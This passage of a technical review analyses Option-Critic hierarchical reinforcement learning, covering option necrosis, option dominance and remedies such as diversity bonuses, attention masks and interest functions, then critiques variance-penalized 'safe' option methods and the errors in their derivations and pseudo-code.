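Liu and Jing could check each cell of the grid because they knew which actions shorten the route to the goal. They call an option necrotic in a cell if its preferred action there doesn't shorten the route. The next table comes from agents trained with the step penalty and no random actions, in a grid where half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell. The column for random choices contains calculated values, explained below.

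| Options | All options wrong, % of cells | All wrong if options chose at random, % | A right option exists but the agent picks a wrong one, % | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 0 | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 17.6 | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 32.9 | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 220.5 |

The average option was wrong in about 59 per cent of cells however many options the agent had. But with more options, they were less likely to all be wrong in the same cell, and the agent reached the goal sooner because it could pick one that happened to be right. The result with the goal reward was similar, and the chance that all the options were wrong in the same cell fell from 47.5 to 3.3 per cent.

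How much had these options learned at all? In 65 of the 103 cells, two of the four actions shorten the route, and in the other 38 only one does. An option that chose its action at random would therefore be wrong half the time in some cells and three quarters of the time in the rest. The share of cells in which K such options would all be wrong is

[65 × (1/2)ᴷ + 38 × (3/4)ᴷ] / 103

This matches the measured figures to within 0.2 percentage points for every number of options. The intra-option policies in this experiment seem to have learned nothing about the way to the goal. Instead, the policy over options learned which of several arbitrary directions was best in each cell. That would also explain why forcing options to end at every step made no difference.

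Liu and Jing conclude from the same numbers that the options' failures overlap. They calculate that if eight options failed independently, all of them would be wrong in 1.5 per cent of cells, whereas the measured figure is 3.9 per cent. They estimate that the eight options were equivalent to about six independent ones. But their calculation treats every cell as equally hard, and allowing for the cells with only one right action removes the overlap.

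In one representative run, adding random actions during training reduced the number of cells where a single option was wrong from 62 to 37. But going from one option to eight raised the average option's error rate by 21 percentage points, and the agent took 135 more steps to reach the goal. Each option got a smaller share of the training, and the agent also had to learn to choose among them.

### Does this happen outside the four rooms?

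Liu and Jing also trained neural-network agents in two continuous versions of the maze, where the agent controlled either its position or its acceleration. With one option and no added exploration, these agents took 977 and 970 steps on average, close to the limit of 1,000. Adding random actions cut these averages to 299 and 250, and adding an entropy bonus cut them to 207 and 156. With the entropy bonus, performance again got steadily worse as the number of options rose from one to eight.

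The agents that controlled acceleration had a temperature of 0.5, so the failure doesn't require an extreme setting. However, the evidence for necrosis in the continuous mazes is indirect, because nobody can list the right action for every state. The evidence is that the agents failed and that more exploration helped. Both mazes also had the same floor plan as the grid.

The entropy bonus that Bacon and colleagues used on Atari already partly counteracted necrosis, so necrosis probably explains less of those agents' behaviour. The redundancy result is well supported for the four-rooms experiments that made Option-Critic known, but the size of the effect in larger problems is unknown.

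### How one option takes over

Options that do keep learning compete for training data. *Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. An option that has had some training usually looks better than one that still behaves randomly, so the agent picks it more often and trains it further. If an agent with four options picks the best-looking one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random from all four, the best-looking one gets 92.5 per cent of the choices and each of the others gets 2.5 per cent.

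The termination gradient makes this worse by cutting weaker options short, so they collect even less data. An option that would have become the best with more practice may never get that practice.

In a typical four-rooms result from *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022), one of the agent's four options ran 88 per cent of the time, another ran 12 per cent, and the other two never ran.

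Options duplicate one another because they all learn from the same reward, and in any given state the same action is best for all of them. Nothing in the objective favours different options over identical ones. A single policy is enough to maximise the return, so a set of identical options can be optimal.

Sharing data between options helps the neglected ones but tends to make the options alike. Forcing options apart to avoid duplication can leave each with too little data to learn from.

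### Rewarding options for being different

In *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, Kamat and Precup tackle duplication by adding a bonus to the task reward:

r′ = (1 − w) r + w H(π₁, π₂), where H(π₁, π₂) = −Σ_a π₁(a|s) log π₂(a|s)

H is the cross-entropy between the two options' action probabilities, and the weight w sets how much diversity counts relative to the task. In the four-rooms environment, when there are more than three options, the agent averages H over six sampled pairs of options.

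For example, if both options go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the bonus is about 0.33. If they prefer opposite directions to the same degree, it is about 2.08. But if both options choose at random, the bonus is 0.69, higher than 0.33 even though the options are still identical. So the bonus partly rewards randomness, which may help because it keeps options exploring.

The bonus alone didn't prevent dominance. On a simulated two-legged walker, one option still took over and performance dropped. Kamat and Precup therefore also replaced the termination gradient, and trained β to maximise the average of

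β_ω(s) D(s), where D(s) = (H in state s − mean H) / standard deviation of H

The mean and standard deviation come from recently visited states. D is positive where the options differ more than usual and negative where they differ less, so the update raises β in some states and lowers it in others. The update doesn't depend on which option has the higher value, so an option no longer terminates just because its value is lower.

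In the four rooms, this agent learned at about the same speed as Option-Critic. After the goal moved, it needed almost 70 fewer steps per episode than Option-Critic during the recovery, averaged over 300 runs. The bonus did not contribute to this result, because Kamat and Precup switched it off in tasks with rare rewards, including the four rooms, where the agent might otherwise pursue diversity instead of the goal. The improvement came from the new termination rule, or possibly from its settings, since each method had its own tuned learning rate for terminations.

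In averages over 20 runs on simulated robots, agents with both changes used both options and kept improving after Option-Critic had stalled. On most of these tasks, however, their learning rate was also one third of Option-Critic's, which may account for some of the difference.

Liu and Jing suggest judging such methods by how independently the options fail, which is a more direct test than the final score. But diversity alone can't turn bad options into useful skills. In the four rooms, the most diverse set of four stuck options would cover all four directions in every cell. One option would always move the right way, but the set would offer only the same choices as the four primitive actions.

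### Giving each option its own part of the problem

Chunduru and Precup keep one option from taking over by limiting what each option can observe. Each option ω has an attention mask m_ω, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry for each part of the observation. The option receives

o_ω = m_ω(s) ⊙ s

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The option's policy, value and termination function all depend on o_ω instead of s. The agent learns the parameters φ of the mask by

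φ ← φ + α_φ ∂[Q_Ω(o_ω,ω) + L]/∂φ

In the four rooms, the term L penalises masks that resemble one another and masks that change sharply between neighbouring cells on the agent's path.

When the observation is a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 everywhere else, an option whose mask is 0 in several cells receives the same all-zero list in each of them, so it can't learn a different action for each cell. The option's value in those cells tends to stay low, and the agent picks another option.

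In an example run of Chunduru and Precup's agent with attention, the four options accounted for 19.5, 34.3, 8.1 and 38.1 per cent of the agent's steps after training. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of an option's share was 17 to 19 percentage points, compared with 27 to 33 for Option-Critic. The agent with attention also learned faster than Option-Critic. Chunduru and Precup then blocked a doorway, froze most of the network and trained the rest on the changed maze. The agents with attention recovered, while ordinary Option-Critic failed completely in several runs.

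Eight options were too many for this method with the same settings. Some of the ten runs didn't converge in time, and Chunduru and Precup acknowledge leaving those out of the learning curve. In their example with eight options, three accounted for 86 per cent of option use. On Atari games, with two options and five runs per game, the method learned about as fast as Option-Critic and finished slightly ahead.

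The masks might also help an observer understand where an option will run, but only imperfectly, because options still ran with a probability of 0.17 in states where their mask was below 0.01.

### Learning where each option belongs

An agent can have a good option and still fail to use it. In the experiment with eight stuck options, the agent picked a wrong option in 43 per cent of cells although a right one was available. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, address this by restoring a version of the initiation sets that Bacon and colleagues had dropped. A set is hard to learn by gradient because a state is either in it or not. They replace it with an interest function i_ω(s), a positive number that can change gradually, and use it to adjust the policy over options:

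π_I(ω|s) = i_ω(s) π_Ω(ω|s) / Σ_ω′ i_ω′(s) π_Ω(ω′|s)

If π_Ω picks two options equally often and their interests in a state are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The interest parameters z follow the gradient of the return:

z ← z + α_z β_ω(s′) [∂π_I(ω′|s′)/∂z] Q_Ω(s′,ω′)

The factor β_ω(s′) appears because the agent uses the options' interest functions only when the previous option stops. The update raises an option's interest in states where the option is valuable.

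In the four rooms, Khetarpal and colleagues compared Option-Critic with agents that had interest functions, but fixed the policy over options, π_Ω, to pick every option equally often. Only the agents with interest functions could therefore learn which options to choose. Averaged over 70 runs, they needed about 100 fewer steps than Option-Critic, and their options specialised in different rooms, while Option-Critic's ended everywhere. The test shows that learning where to use options is valuable, but not that interest functions do this better than an ordinary learned π_Ω.

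In a later test, both agents learned π_Ω. A simulated cheetah with two options first earned reward for running forward and then for running backward. With interest functions, it kept one option for running forward and used the other for running backward, whereas with Option-Critic both options ended up running backward and the agent lost its earlier skill. Khetarpal and colleagues note that interest functions sometimes also prevented one option from dominating and the agent from switching options frequently, although they weren't designed to do so.

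For safety, interest functions are weaker than initiation sets, because a learned interest that is always above zero can make an option unlikely in a state but can't forbid it.

### Training the choice with a standard method

*DAC* (Zhang and Whiteson, 2019) improves the choice of options by changing how the agent learns to choose them. In many robot tasks, policy-gradient methods such as PPO work better than methods that learn values and pick the highest. But Option-Critic's formulas are specific to options, so a designer can't simply replace them with PPO. DAC (double actor-critic) turns the problem into two ordinary MDPs that share the same experience and reward.

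In the upper MDP, the state is the pair (ω̄,s), where ω̄ is the option that brought the agent to s, and the action is the option to run next. Its policy combines stopping and choosing:

π_H(ω|ω̄,s) = (1 − β_ω̄(s)) I(ω=ω̄) + β_ω̄(s) π_Ω(ω|s)

In the lower MDP, the state is (s,ω), the action is a primitive action, and the policy is π_ω(a|s). Any policy-gradient method can train either policy while the other stays fixed. In practice, Zhang and Whiteson update both from the same data because this is more efficient.

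The agent needs only one critic, because the values in both MDPs come from the option values Q_Ω(s,ω). A state's value in the lower MDP is the option value itself, and its value in the upper MDP is the average of the option values under π_H, which is the value upon arrival U. The formula for π_H also weights π_Ω by β, which Riemer and colleagues found missing from some earlier systems, so the agent can correctly train π_Ω at every step.

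DAC did better than Option-Critic on simulated robots, but most of the gain came from PPO. When Zhang and Whiteson trained DAC with A2C, an older method, instead of PPO, it performed about as well as Option-Critic.

DAC still trains only the option that is running, and termination probabilities still rise during training, although π_H tends to pick the same option again. An unused option may be useful later, however. One of the simulated cheetah's four options hardly ran while the task was to run forward. When the task changed to running backward, the agent developed that option into a way of pushing with the right leg.

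### Letting every option learn from every step

In Option-Critic, an option learns its actions only from steps taken while it was running. With eight equally used options, each gets an eighth of the data. Klissarov and Precup instead update all the options after every step, weighting each by how likely it was to be running. Suppose option ω̄ brought the agent to s. The weight of option ω is then π_H(ω|ω̄,s), the same probability as in DAC. After the agent takes action a, the intra-option policies change by

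θ ← θ + α_θ Σ_ω π_H(ω|ω̄,s) [∂log π_ω(a|s)/∂θ] Q_U(s,ω,a)

In the earlier example with two options, option 1 gets a weight of 0.75 and option 2 a weight of 0.25. Ordinary Option-Critic would apply the whole update to one of them.

Over many visits, each option's total weight is the same under both rules, because an option runs with this probability. The new rule replaces occasional large updates with frequent small ones, which makes learning less noisy. An option that π_Ω almost never picks still gets almost no weight, so the rule doesn't directly remove the rich-get-richer effect.

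The update may help neglected options in another way. The action a comes from the option that ran, which is often the best-trained one, and the update can make a more likely in the other options too. When Klissarov and Precup update the option values, they correct for the difference between policies using the ratio of the two options' probabilities for a. They consider this correction unnecessary for the policies, so neglected options probably learn partly by imitating the option that ran.

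That would explain why options became more alike in the four rooms when the agent updated all of them at every step. Updating all of them on only some steps restored part of the diversity. In Mountain Car, the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill and estimates values from features of the state. There, updating all options more often had no clear effect on diversity but gave better final scores.

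In the four rooms, the new agent matched Option-Critic's performance in about half as many episodes, averaged over 50 runs. Klissarov and Precup also used a simulated walker to compare the new agent with one that used interest functions. The scores below are averages, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Method | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to all options | 617 (98) | 574 (76) | 535 (81) |
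| Interest functions | 326 (92) | 238 (55) | 212 (64) |

Updating all options nearly doubled the score with two options and more than doubled it with four or eight, but both methods did worse as options were added. This resembles the four-rooms result for agents that explore well, where adding options only gave the agent more to learn. Klissarov and Precup suggest that the robot tasks may be too simple to need eight options.

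Options also tended to last longer on two of the robot tasks, without a deliberation cost. In one, a four-legged robot used one option to move forward and the other to get around walls. However, runs varied widely, and some still ended with one option dominating or with constant switching.

### Comparisons with agents that have no options

All of these remedies improved on Option-Critic in at least some tests. It is harder to outperform a strong agent that doesn't use options, which is PPO in most of these studies.

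When the task stays the same, the results are mixed. DAC performed about the same as PPO on three of four robot tasks and much better on the fourth, a simulated swimmer. Zhang and Whiteson had expected little difference, partly because learning the options takes extra effort. PPO did better than interest functions while the simulated cheetah was learning to run forward. The main exception is the diversity method, which Kamat and Precup report beat PPO on a range of standard robot tasks, including a humanoid with many joints. However, they tuned the weight of the diversity bonus separately for each task, from 0.2 to 0.7, and PPO has no such setting.

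The results are better when the task changes partway through training:

- DAC beat all the other methods by a wide margin in three of six pairs of tasks, and was among the best in the other three. Zhang and Whiteson left out pairs where PPO learned almost nothing in the second task.
- With interest functions, the cheetah adapted fastest to running backward and reached the highest score. In a T-shaped maze with two goals, an agent with interest functions recovered after Khetarpal and colleagues removed the goal it visited most, while PPO didn't recover in the time allowed.
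- Updating all options beat PPO on three modified robot tasks. In a visual maze where the change was mild, PPO recovered well without options. In a harder one, agents with options adapted better.

Most of these averages come from only six to ten runs, but they are consistent with the original four-rooms experiment, where Option-Critic recovered faster after the goal moved. Options seem to have a real advantage over ordinary PPO when a task changes, but a much smaller one when it stays the same.

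It is less clear that this advantage comes from reusable skills. A PPO agent that has mastered one task may take nearly the same action every time and explore too little to discover that the task has changed. An agent with several options has other policies to try, even if none of them is a useful skill. In the four-rooms environment, taking random actions 10 per cent of the time gave an agent with a single option most of the benefit of having eight. It would be easy to run the same control here by letting PPO explore more after the task changes and measuring how much of the advantage of options remains.

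## Does penalising variance make learned options safer?

The agents described so far try only to maximise their average return, so they do not favour a route that always works over one that earns the same on average but sometimes ends badly. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) addresses this by penalising options whose results are hard to predict. A revised version appeared in a journal three years later (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), and Klissarov and colleagues list it in their survey as a way of learning safe policies. Jain and Precup also developed a method that penalises the variance of the whole return.

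### Safety as predictability

Jain and colleagues call behaviour safe if it avoids states where the outcomes of actions are very uncertain. They are concerned with randomness in the environment itself, such as ice on which a robot sometimes slips, and not with gaps in the agent's knowledge. They measure this randomness with the TD error. Once the critic is accurate, the error averages zero, so any error that remains on a single step is due to chance. Gehring and Precup had used the size of the TD error in 2013 to judge how controllable a state is. Jain and colleagues define the controllability of a state-option pair as the negative of the error's variance:

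C(s,ω) = −Var[δ | s,ω] = −E[δ² | s,ω]

The second equality holds because the mean error is zero. Controllability is 0 for a perfectly predictable pair and falls as the noise grows. The agent then maximises

J = E[Q_Ω(s₀,ω₀) + ψ C(s₀,ω₀)]

where the average is over the pairs in which an episode may start. The weight ψ sets how much predictability counts, and ψ = 0 gives ordinary Option-Critic. With ψ = 0.1, a pair worth 40 whose TD error has a variance of 225 scores 40 − 22.5 = 17.5. A fully predictable pair worth 30 scores higher.

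The gradient for the intra-option policies has two parts. The first is the usual intra-option policy gradient. The second comes from the penalty:

−ψ Σ_a [∂π_ω₀(a|s₀)/∂θ] δ(s₀,ω₀,a)²

The penalty makes an action less likely in proportion to the squared error that follows it. The first part adds up contributions from every state-option pair the agent visits, but the penalty covers only the pair in which the episode starts. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the extension to later pairs for future work.

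In the Safe Option-Critic derivation, the penalty doesn't change the termination gradient, and no penalty is added to the policy over options. The paper argues that safety is handled within each option, so the agent can pick the option with the highest return. The hope is that a hierarchy built from safe options will be safe as a whole.

Under this division of labour, π_Ω can still choose a risky option. Suppose one option goes around a patch of ice and another takes a shortcut across it. If the ice does not lower the average reward, the shortcut has the higher expected return, and π_Ω picks it. In Jain and colleagues' four-rooms test, each option avoided the risky area in only part of the grid, and they found the combined behaviour more reasonable than that of the individual options. So an overseer could not assume that any one of those options was safe by itself.

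### The equations and the algorithm penalise different things

The published equations penalise much less than the description suggests. The following derivation does not appear in either version of the paper, but it takes only one substitution. The journal version defines the TD error as

δ = R + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) U(ω,s′) − Q_U(s,ω,a)

where R is the reward the agent actually receives. By the Bellman equation, Q_U(s,ω,a) is the average reward r(s,a) plus the same discounted sum. The two sums cancel, which leaves

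δ = R − r(s,a)

The penalty covers only noise in the immediate reward. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The outcome depends on chance, but the penalised error is zero. The 2018 version uses the average reward r(s,a) instead of R. With exact values, its error is zero everywhere, and so is the penalty.

The algorithm in both versions uses a different error, computed from the state that the agent actually reached:

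δ = R + γU(ω,s′) − Q_U(s,ω,a) = [R − r(s,a)] + γ[U(ω,s′) − Σ_s″ P(s″|s,a) U(ω,s″)]

The second bracket is transition noise, the gap between the value of the state the agent reached and the average value of the states it might have reached. In the coin-toss example with γ = 0.99, this error is +4.95 or −4.95, so its square is about 24.5. The algorithm therefore matches the stated aim more closely than the equations do.

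Jain and colleagues' derivation of the gradient doesn't fit the sampled error that the algorithm penalises. They drop the derivative of δ because they take it to be zero, which is true when δ is R − r(s,a). But the sampled error depends on U(ω,s′), which changes with both the intra-option policies and the termination functions. The algorithm therefore leaves out part of that error's gradient, and the result that termination needs no change doesn't apply to it.

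The gradient formula contains one penalty term for the first pair, but the pseudo-code stores that pair's squared error and applies the penalty again at every step of the episode. The same penalty therefore counts 100 times in a 100-step episode, so the effective weight of ψ depends on the episode's length.

### Tests on ice and in a puddle

For the four-rooms test, Jain and colleagues placed a patch of frozen cells in one hallway. In the journal version, entering a frozen cell gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15 (a variance of 225). Other cells give 0 and the goal gives 50. An agent that maximises only average return therefore gains nothing by avoiding the frozen cells.

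Agents with four options trained for 500 episodes in each of 50 runs. With ψ = 0.1, the returns varied less between runs. In a separate count of visits after training, the ordinary agents used both hallways about equally, while the penalised agents mostly used the one without ice.

The second test was a continuous square with a puddle in the middle, where rewards had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. Agents with two options and ψ = 0.015 again had less variable returns and entered the puddle less often.

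Jain and colleagues tuned the penalised and ordinary agents separately, so these comparisons changed the step sizes as well as the penalty. In the four rooms, the penalised agent used step sizes of 0.5 for its critic and 0.1 for its termination functions, while the ordinary agent used 0.1 and 0.01. In the puddle test, all three of the penalised agent's step sizes were five times larger than the ordinary agent's. They also varied only ψ in the four rooms, and ψ = 0.1 gave the highest average return and clearly reduced its spread. The step sizes therefore probably don't explain the whole effect.

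A bigger problem is that Jain and colleagues judge safety mainly by the standard deviation of returns across training runs, which mixes the risk of a finished policy with luck during learning. If a better step size helped all 50 agents find the goal early, the standard deviation would fall even if they all still walked over the ice. The visit counts are better evidence because they record what the trained agents did.

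The 2018 version also reports less spread and faster learning in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. Neither the reward nor the cart's motion is random, so an accurate critic would leave nothing to penalise. The penalty must therefore have acted on the critic's errors, which were probably large because the agent sorted each measurement into only three or six ranges. If the benefit was real, it did not come from avoiding risk in the environment.

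### Tests on Atari games

Jain and colleagues also added the penalty to A2OC, the deep version of Option-Critic with a deliberation cost, and called the result Safe-A2OC. They trained agents with four options on three games for 80 million frames and tested each agent on 100 games. The journal version describes the scores as averages over five random seeds. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
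|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A2OC) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

With the best ψ for each game, Safe-A2OC scored higher than A2OC in all three games, by about 19 per cent in Ms. Pacman and 22 per cent in Amidar. The gain in Q*Bert is only about an eighth of A2OC's standard deviation, so it may be chance. Picking the best of four ψ settings after seeing the scores also favours Safe-A2OC, although Jain and colleagues did tune A2OC's exploration rate.

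The results are very sensitive to ψ. In Q*Bert, the score was 16,881 without a penalty, 14,490 with ψ at 0.10, and 1,478 with ψ at 0.15. Jain and colleagues found that agents with a high ψ explored too little. In Amidar, the score fell, rose and fell again as ψ increased, which suggests that some of the differences come from variation between training runs.

Five seeds are too few to separate that variation from the effect of the penalty, and it is unclear how the table uses them. The 2018 version had the same scores and standard deviations, but described them as results over 100 games and didn't mention five seeds.

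The spread also did not fall steadily as ψ increased. In Ms. Pacman, it was highest at ψ = 0.05. In Q*Bert, it was lowest at ψ = 0.25, but the agent scored less than 2 per cent of the baseline there, and an agent that always fails early gets similar scores each time.

The equations also don't obviously explain such large effects. An Atari game opens on much the same screen each time, so a penalty on the first pair should affect little beyond the opening move. The penalty's effect may have spread through the network's shared weights, especially if the code applied the penalty at every step, as the pseudo-code does.

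Jain and colleagues offer a different explanation, from watching the agents play. In one recorded game of Ms. Pacman, the penalised agent ate the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and it survived longer than the ordinary agent. They take this as a sign that it had learned where the rewards vary. But power pellets also let the player earn bonuses by catching ghosts, which can make rewards more variable. One game from each agent isn't enough to tell which effect mattered.

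### Penalising the variance of the whole return

A penalty on the first step can miss nearly all the risk in an episode. Jain and Precup's *Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance* instead penalises the variance of the whole return. It writes this variance as σ(s,ω,a) for an agent that takes action a in state s with option ω running. (σ usually stands for a standard deviation, but here it is the variance.) The objective becomes the average of Q − ψσ over the starting pairs.

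To learn σ step by step, the agent uses a recursion from Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*:

σ(s,ω,a) = E[δ² + γ² σ(s′,ω′,a′)]

The derivation starts from the gap between the actual return G and its expected value Q. If G′ and Q′ are the same quantities one step later, then

G − Q = δ + γ(G′ − Q′), with δ = R + γQ′ − Q

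Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. The first is δ². The second, γ²(G′ − Q′)², averages to γ²σ′. The third, 2γδ(G′ − Q′), averages to zero because δ is fixed once the reward and the next state, option and action are known, while G′ still equals Q′ on average.

The result is a Bellman equation with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ, so the agent can learn σ by temporal differences. Sherstan and colleagues studied this direct method for agents with a fixed policy. An older method estimates the average squared return and subtracts the square of the average return, which can produce negative variances while the two estimates are still changing. In small test problems, the direct method was at least as accurate as the older one and usually more stable. Sherstan and colleagues also proved that moderate errors in the values cause only proportionate errors in the recursion.

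#### An example with late noise

Suppose an agent always takes the same path, with γ = 0.99. Its steps are numbered from 0, so the reward for step t is discounted by γᵗ. Steps 3 and 4 cross ice, where the reward noise has a variance of 225, and nothing else is random. Working backwards from the last noisy step gives these values.

| Step | Average δ² | Variance of the return from here, σ |
|---|---|---|
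| 4 | 225 | 225 |
| 3 | 225 | 225 + 0.9801 × 225 = 445.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 436.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 428.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 419.5 |

Safe Option-Critic penalises only the squared error δ² at step 0, which is 0 under either definition of δ. But the return has a variance of about 419, or a standard deviation of about 20.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. It gets there at step 10 if it crosses the ice and at step 20 if it takes a detour, so the discounted rewards are 45.2 and 40.9. If the variance penalty applies only to the first step, the agent crosses the ice. If the penalty applies to the whole return, with ψ = 0.1, the score for crossing the ice falls to 45.2 − 41.9 = 3.3, and the agent takes the detour.

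Penalising the reward noise of every step would be better than penalising only that of the first step, but it would still be different from penalising the variance of the return. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, for methods without options, that the policy with the least variance in its per-step reward need not have the least variance in its return. For example, a random gain on one step and an equal loss on the next almost cancel in the return, although the reward on each step is noisy.

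#### Why Safe Option-Critic avoided the ice anyway

In the four-rooms test, episodes could start in any cell except the goal, so some started right beside the ice. In those episodes, the agent received the full penalty when it stepped onto the ice as its first action. The agent stores its intra-option policy by cell, so what it learns there also applies when it reaches the same cell from elsewhere. If it stops entering the ice from the neighbouring cells, routes through that hallway stop working, and the agent learns to prefer the detour from cells further back.

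With 500 episodes and about a hundred cells, only about five episodes started in each cell, but that could be enough to rule out an action. At a step size of 0.01 and ψ = 0.1, a squared error of 225 lowers the action's preference by 0.225 relative to the others. The softmax divides this by the temperature of 0.001, so if the four actions were equally likely before, a single penalty makes that action practically impossible. Some of the caution in this test may therefore be the same kind of early, permanent commitment as policy necrosis.

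Jain and colleagues mention random restarts as one way to account for risk in the rest of the environment. A robot that always starts at the same charging station would not have this protection.

#### Changing all three parts

The second method also removes the assumption that only the intra-option policies need to consider risk. Jain and Precup change the three updates as follows:

- the intra-option policy makes an action more likely in proportion to Q_U(s,ω,a) − ψσ(s,ω,a);
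- the termination function follows the signal A_Ω(s′,ω) − ψ[σ(s′,ω) − σ(s′)], where σ(s′) is the average variance over the options the agent might pick, and a negative signal makes stopping more likely;
- the policy over options makes an option more likely in proportion to Q_Ω(s,ω) − ψσ(s,ω).

In the earlier example, option 1 was worth 5 and option 2 was worth 7, and the agent picked each half the time. Option 1 had an advantage of −1, so it tended to stop. If their returns have variances of 10 and 50, which average 30, and ψ = 0.1, the signal for option 1 becomes −1 − 0.1 × (10 − 30) = +1, so the agent tends to keep the less rewarding but steadier option. Variance now affects which option the agent follows, whereas in Safe Option-Critic the agent chose among options by return alone.

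### Errors in the proof and the pseudo-code

The recursion is correct, but Jain and Precup's proof of it is not. In their appendix, δ contains the average value over all possible combinations of next state, option and action, instead of the value of the combination that occurs. They then treat the average of (G′ − E[Q′])² as σ′. But σ′ measures the spread of G′ around the value of the combination that occurs, so it leaves out how much the value varies between combinations.

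The coin toss between states worth 10 and 0 shows the error. If nothing after the toss is random, the variance of the return is 0.9801 × 25, or about 24.5. With their δ, both δ² and σ′ are zero, so the recursion would give 0, whereas the sampled δ that Sherstan and colleagues use gives 24.5.

The gradients have a more serious problem. Changing the policy changes which noisy situations the agent meets, and it also changes δ² itself, because δ contains values that depend on the policy. Jain and Precup leave out this second effect. In *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) apply the same penalty to agents without options and try to prove that the second effect is zero. Their proof replaces the derivative of an average value with the derivative of the single next value that occurred, and in general the two differ.

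A small example, again not in the papers, shows what this leaves out. A coin toss takes the agent to room A or room B. Room B pays nothing. In room A, the agent either takes a prize of 10, with probability p, or leaves it. Each choice has a certain result, so σ is 0 for both, and the variance part of the update gives the agent no reason to change p. But ignoring discounting, the variance of the return from the start is

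100 × (p/2) × (1 − p/2)

which rises from 0 when p = 0 to 25 when p = 1. The update does penalise an action that leads to a gamble, but it misses how later choices push the gamble's outcomes further apart. On the ice, the noise comes mostly from the reward itself, so the omission probably matters less there. Jain, Patil and colleagues also say that their method converges to a locally optimal policy in small problems, but the missing term puts that guarantee in doubt.

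The pseudo-code has a separate fault. When an option stops, the pseudo-code updates the critic for Q as if the agent moves to the option with the largest value, but updates the critic for σ as if the agent moves to the option with the smallest variance. When these are different options, stopping always looks safer or more rewarding than it is. Suppose option 1 has a value of 10 and a variance of 100, and option 2 has a value of 2 and a variance of 1. The critics combine the value of 10 with the variance of 1, though neither option has both. With ψ = 0.1, this combination scores 9.9, while the real options score 0 and 1.9.

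The Q-learning version of *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), a later method for agents without options, avoids this by choosing the next action whose value minus the weighted penalty is highest. In the example, the same rule would pick option 2 and use both of its numbers.

The algorithm also underestimates variance that comes from the agent's own random choices. Its sampled δ averages over whether the option stops and which action comes next, so it leaves out differences between those choices. This underestimate matters little once the policies are nearly deterministic, but could matter early in training.

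### Does the second method reduce risk?

Jain and Precup's four-rooms test improves on the earlier one by using the same step sizes for agents with and without the penalty and by measuring the variance of the return directly. They took policies from 25 training runs and ran each one 100 times from every starting cell. Rewards in the frozen hallway had a standard deviation of 8. With ψ = 0.1, the variance was lower and the agents took a longer route to avoid the hallway. Jain and Precup present the result as a colour map and give no overall figure.

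For robot control, Safe-PPOC adds the penalty to PPOC, the version of Option-Critic based on PPO. Over ten runs each on a simulated cheetah and a humanoid learning to stand up, the scores varied less between runs. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options*, reports the same for a four-legged robot. But these results again show only the spread between training runs, not how much one trained robot's performance varies between attempts.

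Jain, Patil and colleagues did measure that, for PPO agents without options. They ran each trained policy 100 times and averaged the results over several training runs.

| Task | Mean score, PPO | Mean score, with penalty | Variance, PPO | Variance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 660,000 | 400,000 |
| Walker | 3,058 | 2,625 | 1,210,000 | 920,000 |

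The penalty reduced the variance in all three tasks, and the mean score fell by 12 to 16 per cent. Some of the reduction in variance follows from the lower scores alone. If each of the walker's scores had shrunk by 14 per cent, its variance would have fallen by 26 per cent, slightly more than the measured 24 per cent. The walker therefore became no more consistent relative to its mean score. The cheetah's variance fell by more than 90 per cent, far more than its lower scores can explain.

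This method is expected to lower average return. Jain, in *Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance*, suggests that a cautious agent may learn faster at first because it spends less time in noisy areas. With longer training, she expects the ordinary agent to match or exceed the cautious agent's average return, since only the cautious agent gives up return to reduce variance.

Both methods lead agents to avoid noisy rewards in small environments where that noise is the danger. For larger tasks with options, nobody has shown that penalising variance in the whole return makes a trained agent's return vary less.

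### What variance misses

Even a perfect estimate of variance would be a poor measure of harm, because an outcome that is certain has no variance. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. On the first, it always breaks something, at a cost of 200. On the second, it does so one time in ten. The second route has an average cost of 20 and a variance of 3,600. With ψ = 0.1, the weight from the four-rooms tests, the routes score

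- certain damage: −200 − 0.1 × 0 = −200;
- damage one time in ten: −20 − 0.1 × 3,600 = −380.

The agent chooses the route on which it always does the damage.

This result also depends on the units of reward. If the same damage carried a penalty of 20 instead of 200, the routes would score −20 and −5.6, and the agent would choose correctly. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the average by ten but the variance by a hundred, so a designer has to choose ψ again whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

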